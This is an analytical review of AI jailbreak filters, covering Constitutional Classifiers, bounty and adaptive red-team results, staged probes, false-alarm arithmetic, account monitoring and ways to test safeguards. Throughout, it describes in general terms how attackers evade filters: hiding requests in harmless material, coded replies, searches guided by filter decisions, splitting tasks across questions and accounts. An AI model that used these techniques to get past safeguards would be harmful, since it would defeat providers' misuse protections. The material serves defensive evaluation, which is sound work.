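Sharma and colleagues tested a strict prototype and a more practical system, and their best-known results are split between the two. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all of their own attacks.

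The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The test therefore showed that a very strict filter could withstand many hours of human jailbreak attempts, but it did not show whether a filter usable in practice could do so.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated the effect on a long project by treating the best tester's result as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

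On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low partly because many testers had reworded the questions so much that they no longer asked for anything dangerous. One apparent universal jailbreak was actually a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the tester after the output filter had correctly flagged the reply.

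The practical system covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the filter. It blocked more than 95% of prepared jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the unfiltered model. It raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure is rough because it represents only 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Refusals rose more among questions about chemistry.

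### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Further testing exposed a weakness in filtering inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could get a request past the input filter by scattering it through harmless-looking material. Attackers could also get past the output filter, which read only the reply, by having the model answer in disguised terms.

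These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find disguises that preserved more of the model's ability.

An "exchange classifier", which reads the reply alongside the prompt, replaced the two filters. A coded reply is easier to recognize next to the prompt that set up the code. The new filter needed about 50% more compute because it used a larger model to read the replies. Two later designs reduced the compute needed.

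| System | Computing cost compared with two separate filters | Serious jailbreaks found by testers | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

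A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

The savings in computing are much clearer than the gains in security. At the rate seen with two separate filters, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only two could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This is better evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

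Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. This comparison overstates the improvement. The two-filter system refused only 0.073% of real requests when Cunningham's team ran its own version, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third.

### A cheap check on everything and a costly one on little

Running a strong filter on every exchange takes a lot of computing, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. A staged system runs a lighter filter on every exchange and sends only the ones it flags to the strong filter. Suppose the light filter uses 1% as much computing as the model itself and sends 5% of exchanges to a strong filter that uses 50% as much. Filtering then adds an average of 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.5% to the model's computing, compared with 50% if the strong filter checked everything.

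The first filter, which uses less compute than the second, can be oversensitive because a flag only sends the exchange to the second filter for a closer check. Its misses are more serious because those exchanges never reach the second filter. If the first filter catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches about 93%.

Anthropic's two-stage system ran a first filter on all traffic and sent roughly 10% of it to a second. The first filter needed about a third as much compute as the second to check the same text, but it accounted for about 77% of the filters' total compute because it checked everything. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a probe, which reuses activations the protected model already produces. In an example based on an open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate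 language model needs about 8 billion.

The team trained the probe with scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. When a conversation begins harmlessly and turns harmful later, ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the harmless opening too. The team's method gives most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe isn't penalized for scoring the opening as harmless.

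The final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

The 3.5% in the table is the new filters' computing as a share of the older filters' computing, and it matches the worked example only by coincidence. If the older filters added about 24% to the model's computing, as in the 2025 system, the new ones would add about 0.8%.

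Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, but it didn't get answers to all eight questions. The bounty results may understate what the best attackers can do. Testers in the bounty program for the two-stage system without the probe also found no jailbreak that matched an unprotected model on every question, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, which took substantial effort and automated tools.

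### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these but flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Halving the false-positive rate raises the share of correct flags to only about 1.9%.

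A provider that banned every flagged user would therefore ban about a hundred innocent people for each attacker. A milder response, such as sending the request to a weaker model, makes more sense for a single flag. Checking flagged requests with a second filter can also help. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the rest, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are correct. This assumes the second filter doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, but harmless requests that confuse one filter often confuse another.

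### The safety margin and who pays for it

A filter's threshold determines how it treats doubtful requests. Anthropic built a wide safety margin into Claude Fable 5, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
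| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, studying malware to see how it works | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

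Some prohibited techniques are also useful for defense. Security teams regularly practice evading detection, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with it because attackers would benefit more than defenders. A filter can't determine who has permission, so blocking all high-risk requests also stops professionals from doing authorized work.

The requests that filters block as a safety margin are mostly low-risk, so a minor jailbreak gives an attacker little of value. But the margin also affects legitimate users, such as security researchers who lose help with routine work and programmers who trigger the filter while debugging.

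Safety filters have restricted biologists even more. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85% in its tests. Students, doctors and patients asking about lab results gained the most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

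A wide margin therefore most hurts specialists whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Verification can give them more access without loosening the filter for everyone. For example, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several other Claude models with fewer restrictions on biology. But verification is also a burden, and it makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves.

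### Published attacks against filters

Many jailbreaks that work on a model alone fail once a filter is in place. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published attacks against seven models and checked the prompts and replies with six filters. It used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Nearly every kind of attack could be detected by at least one of the filters.

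That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the six filters treated harmless requests very differently. Their results without any jailbreak were as follows.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |

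PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged every harmless request in this test, so its detection rate is not evidence of a usable defense. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 provides better evidence, because as a filter it let through fewer than 5% of the attacks in most cases. It took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample, while LlamaGuard took less than 0.03 seconds.

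The harmless requests were deliberately difficult. One, for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, was paired with a separate request for instructions on making a bomb. Everyday traffic would produce far fewer false alarms.

A filter that did well on direct requests didn't necessarily do well on jailbreaks. LlamaGuard had the best overall accuracy without jailbreaks, at 95%, but it flagged neither the prompt nor the reply in 48% of PAIR's attacks on GPT-4o. Some of those attacks had failed anyway, and an output filter should let a refusal through, so the 48% is not the attacks' success rate.

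Most of the attacks came from research that targeted a model's refusals. The search programs in that research kept prompts that made the model comply, whether or not a filter would block them. An attacker who faces a filter can include its decisions in the search and keep only the prompts that get past the filter and make the model comply. Even without such a search, Xin and colleagues found that attacks with less obviously harmful wording lasted longer against some filters. Their results therefore show that filters stop many existing attacks, but not how the same filters would do against attacks designed to beat them. The models in the study were also old, and the newest was a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

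### Watching accounts and traffic

Automated attacks have beaten leading filters cheaply, but they took hundreds of thousands of queries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports using about $330 and 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. By May 2026, Zhu and colleagues had concluded that a well-resourced attacker could evade the filters on three Claude models with less than 5% loss of capability. The strong bounty results from January therefore don't extend to attackers who can run a search of this size.

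The provider can also notice the attack from the number of queries. The UK AI Security Institute ran its tests on accounts exempt from bans, and says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. The low prices therefore leave out the cost of replacing accounts. The institute advises providers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a filter that examines one exchange at a time is hard to defend against this kind of search.

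Counting flags per account also makes false alarms easier to handle. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests at random, a user who sends 1,000 of them has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of getting five or more flags. An attacker whose search triggers the filter half the time reaches five flags after about ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker sending 660,000 queries would need about 80,000 accounts to keep each one below five flags.

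False alarms are concentrated among certain users. A virologist may trigger the filter every day, so a simple count of flagged requests would single out the specialists whom the safety margin already affects most. A provider needs to look at what the flagged requests have in common. Hundreds of small variations on one prompt suggest a search for a version that passes the filter, while a series of different questions about one research project may be ordinary work. Attackers can also divide their queries among accounts, so the provider has to compare traffic across accounts as well as within them.

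Providers can respond gradually, as when OpenAI moves higher-risk accounts to stricter safeguards. This slows an attacker without cutting off a user over a few false alarms. It can also make the attacker's search less reliable, since a prompt that fails on a flagged account might have worked on a new one.

### When layers add up and when they fail together

OpenAI's published figures suggested that its filters often miss the same attacks, and a test of other filters found a similar overlap. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) measured how much different defenses reduced the success rate of five representative attacks on two older models. When used to check replies, the filters LlamaGuard and WildGuard reduced it by 67.0% and 70.8%, respectively. If their misses were independent, the two together would have left 33.0% × 29.2%, or about 10%, of the original success rate, but they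 left 16.3%. Adding two more filters reduced this only to 12.4%.

Filtering both inputs and outputs worked much better than filtering either alone, but some attacks still succeeded. A pair of input filters reduced attack success by 82.3%, and a pair of output filters reduced it by 83.7%. If their misses were independent, the two pairs together would leave about 3% of the original attack success. They left 5.4%, almost twice as much. These comparisons are approximate because the percentages are averages over several attacks.

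Layering filters can add false alarms as well as protection. If any filter can block a request, attackers and legitimate users alike have to get past all of them. With the combination of four filters, two newer models refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to sound suspicious. They refused 1.2% with a lighter pair of input filters and none without filters.

Anthropic's staged system partly avoids this by averaging the scores of the probe and the separate filter, so a high score from one doesn't automatically block the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that this stopped more attacks than using two separate language-model filters, which also cost more to run. Although all of them learned from similar examples, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the separate filter's than the two language-model filters' scores did with each other. This is probably because the probe reads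 the model's internal activity, while the filters read text.

Filters are most likely to fail together when they share training data, check the same text and have similar designs. If disguising the meaning of a text gets it past one filter, it will then often get past the others. Several layers can also depend on the same software, as in the 2025 test where text kept reaching users after the filter had flagged it. Adding more filters of the same type does little about either problem.

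Luo and Han chose their five attacks because these worked on models without defenses. They acknowledge that this choice may have left out attacks aimed at particular filters. The 94.6% reduction from all four filters is therefore an estimate for attackers who haven't adapted to them.

### Retraining after a new attack

The written rules make a filter relatively quick to change. A developer can edit the rules, have a model write new examples, retrain the filter, and check that it still blocks what it should. Sharma and colleagues used this process to fix weaknesses during development without collecting new examples by hand.

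Anthropic took several weeks to update Fable 5's deployed biology filter. It consulted experts on the rules, produced new training data and retested the filter. After the Amazon report, it retrained the cybersecurity filter in a similar time. A developer could act faster by lowering the filter's threshold, but this would block more legitimate users until the better version was ready.

Retraining a filter works best when the new attack has recognizable features. A search method is harder to block this way, because an attacker can run it again on the retrained filter and get a different prompt. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute warns that improving the filters alone may not be enough. Each new search still takes hundreds of thousands of queries, so frequent updates combined with account monitoring should protect better than either alone.

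Attackers also need expertise. The institute spent months developing its method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic and OpenAI received the results before publication and built specific countermeasures, an advantage they wouldn't have against an attacker who kept the method secret.

### What filters cannot guarantee

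Filters would still have limits even with unlimited training data. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that language models can exist for which no input filter works, if the filter must run much faster than the model and must accept ordinary prompts. A filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and someone would have to make sure that it was safe too.

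The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which lock a message quickly but take a set amount of computing to open. A model with enough time could open a puzzle containing a harmful request, while a faster filter couldn't tell the prompt from a harmless one. If such puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe, no amount of training would fix the filter.

An output filter might still catch the answer when the model writes it in plain language. Ball and colleagues therefore prove separately that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This applies when the harm is hard to recognize, as in a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. It has little bearing on a reply that openly explains how to make a weapon. A related result covers filters that rewrite prompts instead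 of rejecting them.

Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but they argue that weaknesses in security systems have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves used such a flaw to steal more than $60 million.

Some researchers have concluded from formal proofs that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This is right if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. But the proofs don't show that filters fail on any particular commercial model, or that they can't make attacks much harder. The proofs also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Probes do have access, so the proofs don't rule them out, but nobody has proved that probes are secure either.

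Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts is a more immediate problem, and it doesn't depend on cryptography. Testers of the first Constitutional Classifiers tried it. If each question is one a student might ask, a filter that judges every exchange correctly will allow them all. Blocking the parts as well would widen the safety margin, but it would also affect everyone with an ordinary reason to ask.

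Account monitoring can catch some attempts to divide a harmful task into separate questions, but it can't detect questions sent to another company's model or answers found in a textbook. However, the attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, and a novice may not. Filters are therefore likely to protect better against novices than against experts. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled attackers.

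## How should safety filters be tested?

Testers should adapt their attacks to the safety filter they are testing, as a determined attacker would, and also count the harmless requests it blocks. Many published tests only run a fixed list of known jailbreaks and report the share that got through, which can make a filter look much stronger than it is.

### Why a fixed list overstates robustness

A developer can train a filter on any list of jailbreaks it has seen. Suppose a filter trained on 1,000 published jailbreaks blocks 990 of them, but only 600 of 1,000 new prompts built from the same techniques. The attack success rate on the published jailbreaks would be 1%, while an attacker with new prompts would succeed 40% of the time. This gap wouldn't necessarily mean the developer had cheated, since blocking known attacks is part of the developer's job.

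Lists of jailbreak prompts also go out of date. Providers patch prompts that circulate widely, so testing with last year's list mostly measures whether providers have patched it. A framework can recombine the techniques on a list much faster than testers can add to it. In *aiXamine*, models that looked almost equally safe on fixed jailbreaks differed widely in how well they resisted an adaptive attack.

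Keeping test prompts secret helps keep them out of training data, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, uses both public and private prompts for its FORTRESS leaderboard. A model that did much better on the public prompts than on comparable private ones would probably have trained on the public ones. But private prompts become less secret with use, because sending one to a hosted model also puts it in the developer's logs.

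It is also unclear what many lists cover. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, is trying to fix this. Version 0.7 of its jailbreak benchmark classifies single-message attacks by how they work, with each attack in exactly one category. It scores no models, and MLCommons announced it as "not a Benchmark release." MLCommons also recommends sending every request with and without the attack, and checking the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of attack.

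An auditor could use such a classification to see that a test included, for example, forty role-play attacks and no encoded ones. But developers can still train on the attacks it lists, and version 0.7 leaves out attacks that take several turns of conversation.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, is the best evidence against relying on fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses, adapting their attacks to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

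| Kind of defense | Defenses | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every test; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

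In one extreme case, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Defenses trained on known attacks did no better than the others, which suggests that such training gives little protection against an attacker who writes new attacks.

These results don't transfer directly to commercial jailbreak filters. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, while the other ten defenses guard against prompt injection. The search against the separate filters also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a commercial provider would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues deliberately used large computing budgets because they were testing whether a defense could be broken at all, not how much computing that would take. The UK AI Security Institute's later attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters used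 only the replies of a hosted system, so they are closer to what a provider faces. They also succeeded, but needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. This shows that testers who use software alone will miss weaknesses that a large group of people can find. It doesn't show that one expert is better than the software, because if each of 500 people had only a 1% chance of breaking a defense, at least one of them would succeed about 99% of the time.

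No test of this kind can prove a defense secure. After a serious attempt, a tester can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken," as Nasr and colleagues put it. They recommend telling human testers exactly how the defense works, since real attackers may find out. They still think filters are worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

### What each kind of test can establish

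A successful attack in any test proves that a weakness exists. If every attack fails, what that shows about the filter depends much more on who was attacking, what they could see and how long they had.

| Test | What a break shows | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | The developer hasn't blocked attacks already in circulation | The filter stops those attacks |
| Automated adaptive search | Software can get through within a known number of queries | This search failed within its budget |
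| Expert red team | Skilled people can get through in the hours recorded | These experts found nothing in the time they had |
| Open bounty | Somebody in a large and varied group can get through | Nobody reported a working attack for the reward on offer |
| Government test before release | Experts, often with extra access, can get through while there is still time to fix it | Depends on the access and time the developer allowed |

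A developer needs several of these tests because they fail in different ways. A fixed benchmark is easy to repeat after every change to a filter, and can reveal that a fix has reopened an old weakness. Adaptive search covers far more prompts than people can write, but people may think of attacks that its method misses. A bounty brings in more ideas, but participants can keep a jailbreak to themselves if it is worth more elsewhere.

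Government testers can see things that bounty participants can't, such as which layer of safeguards blocked a prompt. They can report that the output filter stopped an attack the input filter missed, which helps a developer more than hearing only that the attack failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* presents testing safeguards as separate from measuring a model's capabilities. Both matter before a release, since a weak filter does little damage if the model is harmless.

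Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and few days to work, all of which can make their conclusions less reliable. A company that announces that outside experts found no serious jailbreak should therefore state how many hours the experts spent testing and what access and information they had.

### Hours of expert work

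The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a measure that is easy to understand and hard to fake. In the UK AI Security Institute's figures, given above, this time rose about fortyfold for some models within six months. Jailbreaks in biology also took about thirty times as long to find as those for other harmful content, a difference that a single figure for a whole model would hide.

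But a single search is weak evidence of the average time needed to find a jailbreak. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. If the chance of success were the same every hour, that result would be compatible with an average anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. Timing several teams working separately would give a much better estimate.

Unsuccessful testing hours are also informative. Participants in Anthropic's bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Under the same assumption, this gives 95% confidence that people like them would need more than about 330 hours on average to find one. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first round, so bounty hunters' hours and specialists' hours shouldn't be added together.

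The time experts need to break a filter also changes for reasons unrelated to the filter. Experts get better with practice, and new software can do part of their work. To tell whether a filter has improved, a tester would need similarly skilled people to attack the old and new versions with the same tools.

### Cost to break

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures robustness by the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which averages $58 for Grok 4.5 and is estimated to be at least $14,200 for the strongest models.

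No filter stops everything, so knowing the price of an attack helps a developer decide how difficult to make it, and for whom. Someone acting alone may give up at $14,000, while a government's hackers could easily afford it. A developer can also compare the price with what an attacker would pay for similar help from another model. Once breaking a model costs more than the alternatives, further spending on its filters mostly sends attackers elsewhere.

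The price depends on the attacker's tools, though, and better software lowers it even if the model stays the same. Timm and colleagues therefore describe the result as a measure of relative difficulty, not an absolute price, for attackers without FAR.AI's software. A random search needs about 16 candidates to find one universal jailbreak for Grok, but only one or two when it is limited to combinations an expert chose. An attacker whose program included the expert's choices could skip most of the search.

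The method of attack matters even more. The leaderboard's $14,200 minimum for Fable 5 applies only to the random search that produced it. The UK AI Security Institute's adaptive search beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 in queries, not counting the accounts a real attacker would lose. The two figures can't be compared directly because the attacks were on different systems.

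Attackers can also share a universal jailbreak. If one person spends $14,200 and passes the result to a thousand others, the cost is about $14 each. A price to break is therefore more useful when reported with how long a provider takes to notice and fix a jailbreak, because one that works for two days does less harm than one that works for six months.

### A minimum standard, and whether buyers should require it

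FAR.AI also used its test to set a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose attacks that other developers already block in their commercial products.

Failing is therefore more informative than passing. A model that fails can be broken with techniques that other developers have learned to stop, so its developer could have done better with published methods. Judge error is unlikely to explain the failure, because FAR.AI's judge rarely counted a failed jailbreak as a success.

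A filter could pass and still have many undiscovered jailbreaks. The standard omits adaptive attacks, and FAR.AI sampled only 1,000 random attacks from a pool of more than 100 million. If one attack in 10,000 were a universal jailbreak, the pool would contain at least 10,000 of them, yet a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 90% of the time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The main benefit would be pressure on developers, because government contracts are valuable and a developer that fixed its safeguards to win one would probably protect the public version too. An agency whose staff use a model for paperwork would itself gain little from the model's resistance to questions about nerve agents. Developers could meet the requirement without new research, since two companies passed in July 2026.

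Developers can get the full version of the report on request, and Timm and colleagues suggest using the same method to generate training data for filters. That is a sensible way to improve a filter, but a filter trained on the 67 techniques could pass a test that uses them and remain vulnerable to others. FAR.AI can reduce this problem by holding back whole techniques, since new combinations of familiar techniques would be an easier test. It says it has already held back some attacks.

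Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that FAR.AI tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Under a purchasing rule, it would be in the awkward position of designing and grading a test for organizations it works with. A government could have a second organization repeat the test.

A contract would also have to specify the model's settings. Timm and colleagues ran most models at or near their highest reasoning level, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. An agency that bought the same model and turned reasoning down to save money wouldn't necessarily get the same protection. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organization GovAI, similarly recommends that developers report separately on each major version of a service, because safeguards can differ between access tiers and platforms.

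Under those conditions, requiring the standard seems a reasonable way to exclude the weakest products. It would be a poor way to choose among products that pass, and used alone it would favor models that refuse too much.

### Why testers need harmless requests

Testers also have to measure false positives, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests.

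The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, combines five tests: a version of FORTRESS, three other public tests, and one that Artificial Analysis built to see whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. It reports each model's refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless requests about the same subjects. The overall score is an average weighted toward refusals.

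Combining the two rates makes models easy to rank, but it can hide large differences. Suppose refusals of harmful requests counted for two thirds of a weighted average. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would a model that refused 85% and answered every harmless request. A hospital and a company that runs a public chatbot might reasonably prefer different models. Buyers should look at both rates, which Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard lists side by side.

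By design, the index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other matters of judgment, where people may disagree most about whether a refusal was a mistake. It tests closed models through the developer's own service, with any filters there, and open-weight models without filters. This fairly reflects what an attacker could do with each, but a company that adds its own filters to an open-weight model will have to test the combination itself.

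Harmless test questions about dangerous subjects trigger more false alarms than everyday traffic, so they can't show how often a filter will block ordinary users by mistake. To measure that, a developer also needs a large sample of real requests. To be 95% confident that a filter blocks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests, a tester would need to run about 3,000 harmless requests through it without a single block.

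An average over all traffic can be misleading too. Suppose a filter blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. Those blocks could be spread evenly across users, or they could all fall on virologists, who would lose a fifth of their requests if they sent one in every 400. The GovAI report recommends publishing false-positive rates on harmless prompts along with results for each kind of biological risk, which would make the second case easier to spot.

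### How results enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries use them. A safety case for a filter has to connect test results to a particular attacker and a particular harm, since a 1% attack success rate doesn't show whether anyone could build a weapon.

Suppose a developer wants to argue that an attacker can't use automated search to break its filter. Adaptive tests show that the search takes at least 50,000 queries, and tests of account monitoring show that the provider suspends a suspicious account within 500 queries. The attacker would then need at least 100 accounts, so the argument depends on whether the provider would notice 100 related accounts, which no filter benchmark measures. The GovAI report finds that current tests concentrate on the model and largely leave out access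 controls and monitoring after release.

A test of a safety filter provides evidence only about attackers like those who took part in it. A fixed benchmark can support the claim that people who copy jailbreaks from the internet will fail, but not that a skilled team will. The developer also has to show how capable the model remains after a jailbreak, because a jailbreak that destroys the model's accuracy is less dangerous.

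OpenAI began moving toward safety cases in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. But its guidelines cover the risks of training a model, not filters against misuse.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. As of November, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, examines alerts from its employees' use of the model, and has outsiders test its most capable models' protections against misuse. OpenAI says requiring stronger evidence slows its releases. It delayed some models,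 including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they didn't yet meet its safety standards.

The delays are evidence that the reviews can change a decision. But OpenAI still judges its own argument, and it loses money when the answer is no. In the same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outsiders who can publish an unfavorable finding are a stronger check than an internal review, although the company controls what they can see.

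### When to test again

Testers should rerun their tests on each new model version, even if the filter hasn't changed, because some attacks worked better on newer Claude and Grok models than on their predecessors. A new filter, a different threshold or a lower default reasoning level can also invalidate old results. After any of these changes, testers should repeat the harmless requests as well as the attacks, since a fix that blocks one jailbreak may also block ordinary work.

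Some triggers for retesting come from outside the company, such as a newly published attack, a confirmed jailbreak or a more capable attacking model. These can weaken a filter even if nobody has changed it. The same 1% failure rate also matters more when the protected model becomes more capable, because its answers are better. The GovAI report therefore calls on developers to state in advance how they will strengthen their safeguards as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how they will reassess those safeguards when new findings emerge.

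Testing on a regular schedule catches changes that no single event reveals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company intends to meet EU and California rules, provides for a reassessment every six months under the EU rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Six months is a long time in this field. The flagship models that FAR.AI tested in July 2026 had successors by November, so a schedule can only supplement the other triggers.

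The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers who follow it are expected to build safeguards that withstand jailbreaking and to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice, and they propose a common way to describe the types and levels of access that evaluators receive. Without a shared description, a developer could call access appropriate whether it gave testers an ordinary account for three days or showed them every filter decision for a month.
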